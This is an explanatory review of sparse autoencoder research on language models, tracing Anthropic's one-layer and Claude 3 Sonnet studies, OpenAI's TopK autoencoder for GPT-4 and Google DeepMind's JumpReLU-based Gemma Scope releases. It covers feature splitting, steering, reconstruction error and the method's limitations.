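| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
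| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

Base64 encodes computer files as strings of letters, digits and two symbols. The base64 latent has a low correlation with the automatic score, mostly because the score also counts strings that have separate latents.

Across all latents in the main SAE, the median correlation with the closest latent in the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The latents are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one training run. But the two transformers had the same architecture and were trained on the same text, so their SAEs could also match because both learned patterns in that text.

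Agreement was weaker for effects on the output. The two Arabic latents' effects on all possible next tokens had a correlation of only 0.23. Both raised the scores of Arabic tokens, but their small effects on thousands of other tokens looked like noise. Bricken and colleagues attribute this noise to interference, which the model can tolerate when those tokens are already very unlikely.

### Comparing latents with neurons

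The researchers chose these latents because they were easy to analyse. To test whether typical latents are as clear, Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated a random sample of latents and neurons without being told which was which. For each, he saw examples from the whole range of activity, which matters because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged only by the examples that activate them most.

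The scale went up to 14 and reflected how specific the explanation was and how well it fitted the examples and the effects on the output. Jermyn scored 412 ranges of activity from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning he could form no hypothesis about the typical neuron. Latents fitted their explanations less well when they were weakly active. This could happen if a latent's direction differs slightly from the feature's.

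In a larger test, Anthropic's Claude wrote an explanation for each latent or neuron and used it to predict that unit's activity on new text. Its predictions were more accurate for latents than for neurons. Claude also judged which next tokens each unit makes more likely, and was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

The test of predicted activity deliberately included many examples where the latent was active. When the researchers reweighted the results to match ordinary text, many latents' scores fell close to zero, while neurons' scores changed less. If a latent is active on one token in 10,000, an explanation that wrongly predicts activity on 1% of tokens gives about 100 false alarms for every correct detection. The explanations are therefore much better at describing what an active latent responds to than at predicting when it will be active.

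A low score for a neuron may also mean that nobody has found the right explanation yet. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a far larger language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function when positive and negative activity are counted separately. Nanda thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. Even if the estimate is right, it may not apply to a layer of 512 neurons.

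### How much of the layer the latents explain

The main SAE recovered 79% of the loss, and the largest recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues consider these percentages overestimates, because a model without its MLP layer is an especially poor baseline. In informal experiments, they reached similar values by training a new transformer with a small MLP layer. The remaining 21% may be harder to explain than the rest, since it probably depends on many rare features.

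In the February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and colleagues report that they later came to think shrinkage was partly responsible for the missing share. They tried a penalty that levels off for strongly active latents, so it doesn't push their activations down. At the same sparsity, the new SAEs recovered more of the loss, often much more. But their latents were much harder to interpret, and some were active on more than 10% of tokens. An SAE can therefore recover more of the loss and still be less useful for interpreting the model.

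In very wide SAEs, most latents fired extremely rarely and on no recognisable kind of text, so a dictionary of 131,072 latents does not mean that the model has 131,072 features. Templeton, Batson and Henighan explain in the February issue that the sparsity penalty probably suppressed these latents before they learned a useful direction.

### The control with shuffled weights

An SAE trained on activation vectors could find patterns in the text that the model merely passes on. To check this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries within each of the trained transformer's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activation vectors. Shuffling keeps the individual weights the same but removes everything the transformer learned about language.

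Many of the shuffled model's latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find convincing explanations for them. The trained model's latents scored higher in the manual ratings. Claude's predictions of which tokens a latent makes more likely were at chance level for the shuffled model, as expected when the output weights are random.

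When Claude predicted activity, however, the latents of the shuffled model had a higher median score than those of the trained model. Single-token latents raised the shuffled model's median, because a description like "fires on the token 'span'" is easy to write and apply. Among the remaining latents, the trained model's scored higher than the shuffled model's, which scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons.

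The control supports the claim that training gives the activation vectors a richer structure than the text alone provides. It also shows that an automatic score based only on when latents are active can favour an untrained model. The latents' effects on the output are better evidence. Later researchers ran similar controls on larger models.

### Feature splitting

The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64 strings, which seemed to fire on all of them. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting, although "latent splitting" would be more accurate.

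Of the three base64 latents in the main SAE, one fires mostly on letters and another on digits. Both make nearly the same next tokens more likely, but the digit latent boosts digits much less. This difference comes from tokenization. Two digits in a row would normally form one token, so a single-digit token is rarely followed by another digit.

The researchers did not understand the third latent until they noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They decoded the strings on which each latent fired most and found ordinary text in all of the third latent's top examples, but in none of the top examples for the other two. The larger dictionary had separated base64 strings that encode text from other base64 strings, a distinction the researchers had not thought to look for.

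Latents for the word "the" split in a similar way. A latent in the smallest SAE fires on "the" in mathematical writing and predicts words like "denominator". Larger SAEs have one latent for "the" in machine learning, which predicts "dataset" and "classifier", and another for abstract algebra, which predicts "quotient" and "subgroup". One of the larger dictionaries has more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. Some latents also merge from one dictionary size to the next, so they do not form a simple tree.

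The SAE's penalty may cause some of this splitting. A model could represent "the" and "physics text" as two features that are active together, but the SAE's penalty is smaller if one latent stands for the combination. Bricken and colleagues accept this possibility but think that representing combinations also helps the model itself predict the next token. With two separate features, each next token's score would be the sum of one number for following "the" and another for appearing in physics. A single feature for "the" in physics can raise the scores of exactly the tokens that are likely in that combination, which allows sharper predictions.

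Their tentative explanation is that the model has a definite set of features, many of them in tight clusters. A small dictionary has to cover each cluster with one broad latent, while a larger one can separate its members. On this view, the exact dictionary size matters less, because a small dictionary coarsely summarizes the same features. Later studies of larger dictionaries and repeated training runs cast doubt on this view.

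The toy model had led the researchers to expect evenly spread features, not clusters. In its main experiments, features interfered only through overlap between their directions, so training spread those directions out as evenly as possible. Bricken and colleagues write that this theory was "missing an important dimension of the problem" because it left out highly correlated features and features with similar effects on the output. The 2022 experiments had included correlated features, but only the features' presence was correlated, not their strength. Those networks also had to output every feature separately, so no two features could share an effect.

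The researchers suspect that features have similar directions more because they have similar effects than because they are correlated. The digit and letter latents for base64 cannot both be active on a single-character token, yet they predict nearly the same tokens. Confusing two features that call for almost the same prediction raises the model's loss very little, so training does less to keep their directions apart. In the toy network, confusing two features raises the loss equally whatever they mean.

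Bricken and colleagues also considered that some features might be continuous families that fill a surface or a higher-dimensional region, rather than single directions. Latents could then keep splitting indefinitely, and there would be no correct number of features. Even so, they became more confident that some version of the superposition hypothesis is true.

### Which assumptions changed

The study replaced invented data with real text and the squared error on known features with next-token prediction. Its MLP layer also does whatever computation helps to predict text, instead of reproducing its input or taking absolute values. However, several toy assumptions reappear in the SAE:

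| Toy assumption | What happened to it in 2023 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers know the features | Human judgement and effects on the output took the place of known features | Replaced |
| Features are sparse and outnumber dimensions | The SAE looks for a sparse description with more latents than neurons | Moved into the method |
| Features are independent and equally sparse | Real text imposes no such rule, but the SAE penalises all latents alike | Moved into the method |
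| Each feature has one direction and is never negative | Each latent has one direction and cannot be negative | Moved into the method |
| The loss is a squared error | The transformer uses cross-entropy, but the SAE uses squared error on its activation vectors | Moved into the method |
| The network only stores features | The MLP layer computes with them | Removed |
| There is no attention or sequence | The transformer has both, but the SAE sees shuffled tokens one at a time | Moved into the method |
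| There is no depth | The transformer has only one block | Kept |

Returning to squared error was useful because it does not favour polysemantic units the way cross-entropy does, so a sparsity penalty can discourage superposition within the dictionary itself.

Using a single block also introduced a simplification that the toy model's absolute-value network did not have in this form. After the MLP layer, the model only multiplies by fixed weights and rescales to produce scores, which it then turns into probabilities. Doubling a latent therefore roughly doubles its effect on every score. This is true of any direction in the layer, even a random one, so a latent's linear effect on the scores is not evidence that the model represents features linearly. In a deeper model, later layers can transform the signal nonlinearly before it reaches the output.

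Bricken and colleagues recognised that this made linear features more likely in their model and their results less likely to carry over to deeper ones. They were somewhat reassured that other researchers had found interpretable latents in multi-layer transformers. In January 2024, Anthropic reported early results from SAEs on the MLP layers of an eight-layer transformer. The latents in its last layer resembled those of the one-layer model, firing on simple patterns and predicting plausible next tokens. Those in the middle layers responded to more abstract properties, such as strong negative emotion or conflict between people.

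## Sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers had trained SAEs on multi-layer models a month before Bricken and colleagues published their one-layer study. In September 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) described SAEs trained on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M.

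In an automatic test like the one in the one-layer study, GPT-4's descriptions predicted activity better for latents than for single dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, or the directions found by PCA and ICA, two standard methods for splitting data into components. This advantage shrank in deeper layers. In layer 4 the latents did about as well as ICA's components, and in the last layer they had hardly any advantage.

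In another test, the model had to finish sentences like "Alice gave a snack to" with a name mentioned earlier. Cunningham and colleagues changed its answer by copying latent values from a sentence with a different name. They had to copy fewer latents than PCA components to change the predictions by the same amount.

Other results were less encouraging. Replacing the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) from 25 to 40, which means the loss rose by about 0.47. On MLP layers, so many latents died that sometimes fewer were left than the layer has neurons. Cunningham and colleagues also found that reconstruction error rose smoothly with sparsity, without a sudden jump, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activation vectors.

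Anthropic reported SAEs on models with billions of parameters in January 2024, alongside its results on an eight-layer transformer. Some of the SAEs' latents responded to the same concept, such as uniqueness, in many languages. The team left open whether such latents were evidence for a "strong superposition hypothesis" or just a useful abstraction.

### Choosing the size of the dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet partly because it has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so training a sparse autoencoder on it takes less compute. They also expected to find abstract features in the middle of the model. Finally, they hoped to reduce the problem of features spread across layers, since the stream adds up the output of all earlier layers.

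The SAE had the same basic design as in the one-layer study, with an L1 penalty. Training compute grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues therefore trained many SAEs with different combinations of the two and recorded which gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. The lowest loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used these trends to choose the learning rates and the number of training steps for the largest SAE.

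| Latents | Share dead | Latents in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many in use.

These scaling laws predict only the training loss. Templeton and colleagues found that a low loss tended to go with interpretable latents, but they had little confidence that the loss was the best measure.

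### Specificity and the comparison with neurons

Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, to rate how well a latent's description matched the text on which the latent was active, because a program can check whether a latent responds to Arabic script but not whether it responds to neuroscience. Opus rated about 1,000 examples, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match), for each of four latents: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure.

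When these latents were strongly active, the text always matched the description well. Weak activity was less specific. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent was also weakly active for similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. This may mean that the model represents related ideas with partial strength, or that the SAE separates them imperfectly.

The ratings measure how often a description is right when the latent is active, but not how often the latent stays inactive on text that fits the description. The team had no unbiased way of generating text about a concept to test this. As a basic check, they tested the bridge latent on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. It had the highest average activity of all latents on every sentence.

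The researchers had picked the four latents for their simple meanings, so they also compared random samples of latents and neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 of each, and its explanations predicted the activity of latents better than that of neurons. Latents were also more specific than neurons in the preceding layer.

The residual stream contains the output of all earlier neurons, so some SAE latents could just be copies of single neurons. In a sample of latents from the smallest SAE, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. These latents do not closely match any single earlier neuron, but they could still match the combined output of a small group. For example, a latent equal to the sum of 12 independent, equally variable neurons would have a correlation of only 0.29 with each.

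One latent from the smallest SAE shows how the team tested a description. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python code, so it could have represented Python errors, typos or bugs in general. It also responded to the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not to a typo in English prose. It responded to division by zero and invalid inputs as well, so the best description was errors in code.

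### Transfer to images

Sonnet can process images, but Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text alone. Many latents still responded to pictures of the things they respond to in text. The researchers gave the model a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge and discarded latents that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift, since some latents respond to almost any image. The bridge latent was the most active of the rest.

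This transfer to images is better evidence that the latents reflect something in Sonnet than clear descriptions of them are. An SAE could learn a latent for text about bridges from patterns in its training text, but it could not learn from text how Sonnet represents a photograph. Sonnet must therefore represent the two in similar directions. But the team chose the images by hand, so we don't know how often the transfer fails. Transfer also doesn't rule out that a latent is a mixture of several directions, if text and images share them.

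### Steering

To test whether latents influence behaviour, Templeton and colleagues fixed one latent at a chosen value for every token and let the rest of the model run. Let a be the activation vector, and let latent i have value fᵢ and direction dᵢ. The team kept the reconstruction error and all other latents unchanged, so fixing latent i at a value v gives

a′ = a + (v − fᵢ)dᵢ.

Steering with a latent therefore means adding a multiple of a single direction. The result depends on that direction, but not on the rest of the dictionary or on how well the SAE reconstructs the activation vector.

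The values below are multiples of the latent's highest activity in the SAE's training data.

| Latent | Value | Effect on Sonnet's output |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | It describes itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | Its directions to a nearby shop include a bridge |
| Code error | 3 | It predicts an error message for correct code |
| Code error | −5 | It ignores a bug and predicts the result of the correct code |
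| Addition | 5 | It reads a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as addition and answers 3 |

The researchers had described these latents from text where they are active, then steered with them on text where most were inactive, so the matching effects are a real test of the descriptions. The researchers also found latents related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from their existence, since a model can represent the concept of lying without itself lying.

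Steering usually had interesting effects only when a latent was set above its maximum on ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues suspect this happens because related latents are normally active together, while steering changes only one. At around 100 times the maximum, Sonnet produced nonsense. Some experiments set latents to negative values, which the SAE cannot produce. These values also had meaningful effects, which is weak evidence that the opposite of a latent's direction can matter to the model, a possibility the non-negativity assumption leaves out.

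The team compared seven latents with simpler directions, each computed from one or two examples of a concept by subtracting Sonnet's activation vectors on contrasting text. The simpler directions worked about as well as the latents in two cases and failed in the other five, though they might have done better with more examples.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the effects of steering 29 Sonnet latents related to social bias and politics. Steering factors between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's scores on a general knowledge test, but accuracy fell sharply beyond that range. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, which set a latent to 10 times its maximum activation, was probably outside that range.

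Within the range, some effects were as expected. For example, two latents for neutrality and balance reduced bias scores in all nine categories tested. Other effects were unexpected. A latent for discussions of gender bias raised the age bias score (by 13%) more than the gender bias score (by 10%). A latent for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a latent about immigration changed them by 3.9%. Anthropic concluded that one cannot always predict a latent's effect from the text on which it is active.

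In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated the main experiments with public SAEs for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They reproduced basic steering, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context. They also struggled to distinguish thematically similar latents. They point out that researchers rely on steering to confirm automatic descriptions and to control models, so its unreliability weakens both uses.

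Steering shows that a direction can change Sonnet's behaviour, often in the expected way, but it is weaker evidence of what the direction does without intervention. Setting an active latent to zero tests this better, because it removes something the model was using.

Templeton and colleagues did this with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which Sonnet completes with "Sacramento". The five latents that contributed most to this answer were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These are plausible intermediate steps, though the researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

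The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between a latent's activity and the effect of removing it was 0.12. A list of the most active latents can therefore be a poor guide to how Sonnet reaches its answer.

### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

Sonnet can name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. To see what determines whether a concept has its own latent, they took 100 to 200 concepts each from chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a prompt naming it, had Sonnet explain the five most active latents, and asked a person whether any explanation singled out that concept.

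The more often a concept occurred in the training data, the more likely an SAE was to have a latent for it. For each of the three SAEs, the chance reached 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. With 12 million latents in use, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. Adjusted for dictionary size, the curves of chance against frequency were nearly the same for all three SAEs.

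By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion latents in use to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. If an SAE also needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, the training data must grow in proportion. Training compute then grows with the square of the number of latents in use, so going from 12 million to a billion would multiply it by about 7,000.

Frequency also determined which features the toy model represented, but there the network itself left out the rare ones. Sonnet has information about the boroughs that have no latent, so here the SAE leaves them out. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether the relevant frequency was in Sonnet's training data or the SAE's, because the two were very similar.

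The reconstruction can represent a concept even if no single latent corresponds to it. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. We therefore cannot use the test to determine whether Sonnet has a separate feature for each borough or combines more general ones, or to estimate how many features it has.

Larger SAEs also divided concepts more finely. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE corresponds to two in the middle-sized one and eleven in the largest. Some latents in the larger SAEs, such as a group about earthquakes, had no counterpart in the smallest.

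### The authors' own list of limitations

The SAEs' training data contained no images and none of the dialogues used to turn Sonnet into an assistant. Templeton and colleagues regard this limitation as superficial and others as much harder to fix.

- Nobody knows the true objective. Reconstruction and sparsity stand in for interpretability, and there is no principled way to weigh one against the other.
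- Features may be spread across layers, and an SAE on the middle layer cannot properly capture those that later layers help to represent.
- The dictionaries are probably orders of magnitude too small. With current methods, finding all the features in every layer would take more compute than training Sonnet did.
- The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, which they believed significantly harmed their SAEs.
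- Attention layers may have their own form of superposition, and interference between weights may obscure how features interact.
- Even a complete dictionary would contain too many latents for people to inspect.
- The theory of features and superposition has had little testing, and some features may occupy higher-dimensional shapes instead of single directions.

The last item is the assumption behind the whole method. Templeton and colleagues were persuaded that the theory is useful in practice, but they assumed it and did not set out to test it.

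### GPT-4 and the TopK autoencoder

A month after the Sonnet study, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) described an SAE with 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4. The team trained it on 40 billion tokens, using the residual stream five sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of its latents were dead, so about 15 million were in use. That was more than in Sonnet's largest SAE, which had about twice as many latents in total.

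They replaced the L1 penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero:

f = TopK(E(a − c)).

The loss is then just the squared reconstruction error. Suppose three perpendicular features have strengths of 5, 3 and 0.4, and an SAE has learned their directions. With an L1 penalty of λ = 1, the best latent values are 4.5, 2.5 and 0. TopK with k = 2 gives 5, 3 and 0, so it removes the weakest feature without shrinking the others.

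To measure shrinkage in trained SAEs, Gao and colleagues held the set of active latents fixed and searched for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. These tended to be higher than the original values for SAEs with an L1 penalty, but not for TopK SAEs.

TopK introduces a different simplification by giving every token the same number of latents. If five features all have strength 3, TopK with k = 2 reconstructs two of them and drops the other three. The number of active features varies even in the toy data. With 400 independent features, each active 5% of the time, the average number active is 20, but it commonly varies between about 15 and 25. Gao and colleagues list the fixed number as a limitation and would prefer to fix only the average number per token.

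Gao and colleagues also measured how much the reconstruction degrades GPT-4's performance. Their SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zeroing the residual stream, but zeroing does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They therefore also estimated how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss as GPT-4 running on the reconstruction, and found that it was 10% of GPT-4's training compute. By this measure the reconstruction error is substantial, though it looks almost negligible from the 98.2% score. Templeton and colleagues give no comparable figure for Sonnet.

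A larger dictionary may not close the gap. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the share of variance left unexplained, given the number of latents n and the number active k. It fitted much better with a term that does not depend on n:

exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

For k = 128 this is about 0.18. The formula implies that even an arbitrarily large dictionary with 128 active latents would leave about 18% of the variance unexplained. If each of GPT-4's activation vectors were a sum of at most 128 directions from a fixed set, a large enough dictionary could in principle reconstruct them perfectly. The remainder could be noise, many weak features, or some structure that is not a sparse sum. We can't determine which from the fit, and the formula extrapolates far beyond the dictionaries anyone has trained.

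Better reconstruction would not guarantee a better explanation either. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token. It could reconstruct everything by having a direction for every possible activation vector, but it would explain nothing. They also found that many of the GPT-4 latents did not yet have a single clear meaning, and OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* acknowledges that there was no good way to check interpretations.

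### A correction or a new model?

Bricken and colleagues used an SAE to describe the activity of neurons in one MLP layer. The SAEs for Pythia, Sonnet and GPT-4 instead describe the residual stream, which accumulates the output of many layers.

The Sonnet study is therefore a new model of a different object from the one in the one-layer study. It is closer to a correction of the main toy network of 2022, which also stores features in a space without neurons. But the toy model was meant to explain polysemantic neurons, and an SAE on the residual stream does not study them directly. Moving to the residual stream also partly undid a gain from 2023, because the SAE describes only what is stored at one point between computations, although Sonnet certainly computes with its features.

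As in the earlier work, latents were easier to interpret than neurons, influenced the output, and split in larger dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues did not repeat the control with shuffled weights or the comparison with a second trained model, which had been the main checks against an SAE that merely learns patterns in its training text. The transfer to images partly makes up for the absence of these checks.

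| Assumption | Sonnet and GPT-4 studies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model is small and made for research | Both are production models | Removed |
| The model has no depth | Both models have many layers, but each SAE sees one | Moved into the method |
| The network only stores features | The models compute, but the SAEs describe stored vectors | Moved into the method |
| The researchers know the features | Ratings by Claude, steering and other indirect measures take their place | Replaced |
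| Each feature has one direction | Each latent still has one direction | Moved into the method |
| Features are sparse | Sonnet's SAEs penalise activity, and GPT-4's allows a fixed number of latents | Moved into the method |

The evidence for linearity improved in one respect. In Sonnet, unlike in the one-layer transformer, half the model's layers lie between the SAE and the output, so the architecture doesn't guarantee that adding a direction will have a sensible effect. It often does have one, which supports the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that some features are directions. This is little evidence for or against the strong form, that all features are directions, because researchers can only steer with the directions their SAEs find.

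The restriction to one layer is easier to test. When Templeton and colleagues removed latents on other prompts, they often found only latents related to the input or the final answer. They suspected that most of the relevant computation happened before or after the middle of the model, and their preliminary results suggested that SAEs on earlier or later layers could reveal some of it.

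## Gemma Scope: sparse autoencoders on every layer of an open model

The Sonnet and GPT-4 studies each examined a single layer of a model whose weights were not public. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained SAEs on every layer of the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, whose weights anyone can download.

Each layer has separate SAEs at three sites: the output of the attention layer just before its last matrix multiplication, the output of the MLP layer, and the residual stream after the MLP layer adds its output.

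| Model | Layers with SAEs | Sites | Latents per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | All 26 | All three | 16,384 and 65,536, with other sizes up to about 1 million at a few layers |
| Gemma 2 9B | All 42 | All three | 16,384 and 131,072, with other sizes up to about 1 million at a few layers |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3 of 46 | Residual stream | 131,072 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned for chat | 3 of 42 | Residual stream | 16,384 and 131,072 |

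Two dictionary sizes at three sites in each of 68 layers give 408 combinations. Most come in several versions with different sparsity, which brings the total to more than 2,000 SAEs. The main release has over 30 million latents, though many probably overlap. Training each SAE took 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and stored about 20 pebibytes (22 million gigabytes) of activation vectors on disk.

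### How JumpReLU works

All these SAEs use JumpReLU, a design that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, had tested on Gemma 2 9B a month earlier. As before, the encoder computes a reading z for each latent. Each latent now also has its own threshold θ, which training adjusts:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 1 when its feature is present and 0.3 when the feature is absent but other features interfere. A ReLU leaves the 0.3 unchanged. The encoder can remove it by subtracting 0.3 from every pre-activation, but this also lowers the 1 to 0.7. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 sets the 0.3 to 0 and leaves the 1 unchanged.

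The penalty is also different. Instead of adding up the latents' values, it counts how many latents are active:

L = ‖a − a′‖² + λ × (number of active latents).

In the earlier example of shrinkage, the feature had strength 1, λ was 0.2, and the L1 penalty reduced the latent's value f to 0.9. With the new penalty, the loss for an active latent is (1 − f)² + 0.2, which is lowest at f = 1 because the penalty is 0.2 however strong the latent is. But the new penalty removes weak features. Omitting a feature of strength v adds v² to the loss and keeping it adds λ, so omitting any feature weaker than √0.2, or about 0.45, gives a lower loss.

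Gradient descent needs to know how the loss changes when a threshold moves slightly. For a single activation vector, it almost never changes, because a small move matters only if the reading lies right at the threshold. The average loss over many vectors does change smoothly. Raising the threshold a little cuts off the few readings just above it. In the example with one feature, each lost reading adds θ² to the squared error and saves λ, so the slope of the average loss is

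(θ² − λ) p(θ),

where p(θ) is the density of readings at the threshold. With λ = 0.2, the slope is negative at θ = 0.3, so training raises the threshold, and positive at θ = 0.6, so training lowers it. It settles at about 0.45. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope from the readings that fall within a narrow window around the threshold. If the window is too narrow, the estimate is noisy, and if it is too wide, the estimate is biased. The penalty acts only on the thresholds, while the encoder and decoder weights learn purely from the reconstruction error.

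JumpReLU drops the L1 penalty's assumption that weak activity is more likely than strong activity, which brings the method closer to the toy model's data. It also drops TopK's fixed number of active latents per token. The method keeps the other assumptions, that latents have fixed directions, cannot be negative, and all carry the same penalty.

The new loss also rewards combining features more than the old one did. Representing two perpendicular features of strength 1 with one latent instead of two cuts the penalty from 2λ to λ, whereas the old L1 penalty fell only to 1.41λ. The new penalty directly trains only the thresholds, so it affects the dictionary indirectly. Lieberum and colleagues list as an open problem whether SAEs learn false combinations of independent features.

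At equal sparsity, JumpReLU reconstructed Gemma's activation vectors at least as well as TopK and better than Gated SAEs, a related design. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this a mild improvement. Fewer than 0.06% of the latents in a dictionary of 131,072 were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and these frequently active latents tended to be harder to interpret.

### Reconstruction, transfer and interpretability

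SAEs on the residual stream damaged Gemma's predictions most, as the first section explained. The damage varied smoothly with depth, so by this measure the middle layer, which the Sonnet study used, is not a special case. The evaluation does not measure whether the latents are equally meaningful at every depth.

Reconstruction error also depends on a token's position in the text. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the error was close to zero for the first few tokens and then rose quickly. It levelled off after about 100 tokens for attention outputs, rose for longer in the residual stream, and peaked around the tenth token for MLP outputs before falling slightly. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention layers do more when there is more earlier text to draw on, while MLP layers mostly process short local patterns. The pattern in the residual stream fits Lubana and colleagues' finding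 that activation vectors occupy more dimensions as a text goes on, which the SAE's uniform penalty does not account for.

The SAEs' performance also varied with the type of text. They did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, probably because a dictionary depends on its training text as well as the network, and these SAEs were trained mostly on English.

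Wider dictionaries gave better reconstructions at the same sparsity, and most of their latents were active less often. To let others study this, Gemma Scope includes a series of SAEs for one layer each of the 2B and 9B models. The number of latents doubles at each step, from 16,384 to 524,288, while the sparsity penalties stay the same.

To test whether SAEs trained on the base model transfer to the chat model, the researchers had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 responses and used the base SAEs to reconstruct its activation vectors. Substituting these reconstructions increased the loss only slightly more than using SAEs trained on the chat model. The base SAEs did less well on variance explained. A possible reason is that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. If so, loss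 after substitution is a poor test of whether a dictionary includes the features that chat training added.

The interpretability ratings come from Rajamanoharan and colleagues. Five people each judged whether one latent from each of 81 SAEs had mostly a single meaning. JumpReLU, TopK and Gated latents received similar ratings. This suggests that better reconstruction did not make latents less interpretable, but the comparison did not include neurons, so it does not show whether latents are more interpretable than neurons.

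In a larger test, Google's Gemini Flash wrote explanations for 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and used them to predict the latents' activity. The results again differed little between the three designs. Predictions for an SAE with random, untrained weights were much worse but still correlated with the true activity. Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanations, which is an easier test than using new text.

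### What the open release changed

Readers of the earlier Sonnet and GPT-4 studies had to rely largely on examples and measurements that the developers chose. With Gemma Scope, anyone could load the language model and its SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues invited researchers to "red-team" the method, and the first question on their list is whether SAEs find a model's true concepts.

They also asked whether the same latents recur from layer to layer. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) tested this within months in *Mechanistic Permutability*. They paired every latent in one layer of Gemma 2 with exactly one latent in the next, choosing the pairing with the smallest total squared distance between the SAEs' weights. Because residual stream vectors grow longer with depth, they first used the latents' thresholds to put the weights on a comparable scale.

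A language model then compared written descriptions of the paired latents. It found almost no pairs with the same meaning in the early layers, but the share rose after the tenth layer. Balagansky and colleagues attribute the early failures mainly to the choice of SAEs, since the number of active latents varied greatly between those layers. Their method also pairs every latent, even when it has no good match. The early failures are therefore weak evidence that Gemma replaces its features, while the later matches are better evidence that some features persist.

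*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) uses a stricter criterion, treating latents in neighbouring layers as the same only if their activity has a correlation of at least 0.95. By this standard, more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in later layers. This need not conflict with the result from looser criteria, because a latent can keep its general meaning while the tokens on which it is active change.

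### Gemma Scope 2 and tools that span layers

When each layer has its own SAE, each SAE gives only a partial view of the model, and researchers have to choose among them. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) describes this choice as difficult and uses a trained router to select a layer for each input. *ScopeSAE* (2026) is another attempt to find features across layers, tested on a small Llama model.

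Google DeepMind addressed the problem with a second release in December 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. Besides SAEs for every layer, the release contains tools that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, describe as a way to study computations that take several steps:

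| Tool | A latent reads | It helps to reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | One site in one layer | The same site |
| Transcoder | The input of an MLP layer | That MLP layer's output |
| Crosscoder | One of four chosen layers | That layer and the later ones among the four |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The input of one MLP layer | The outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones |

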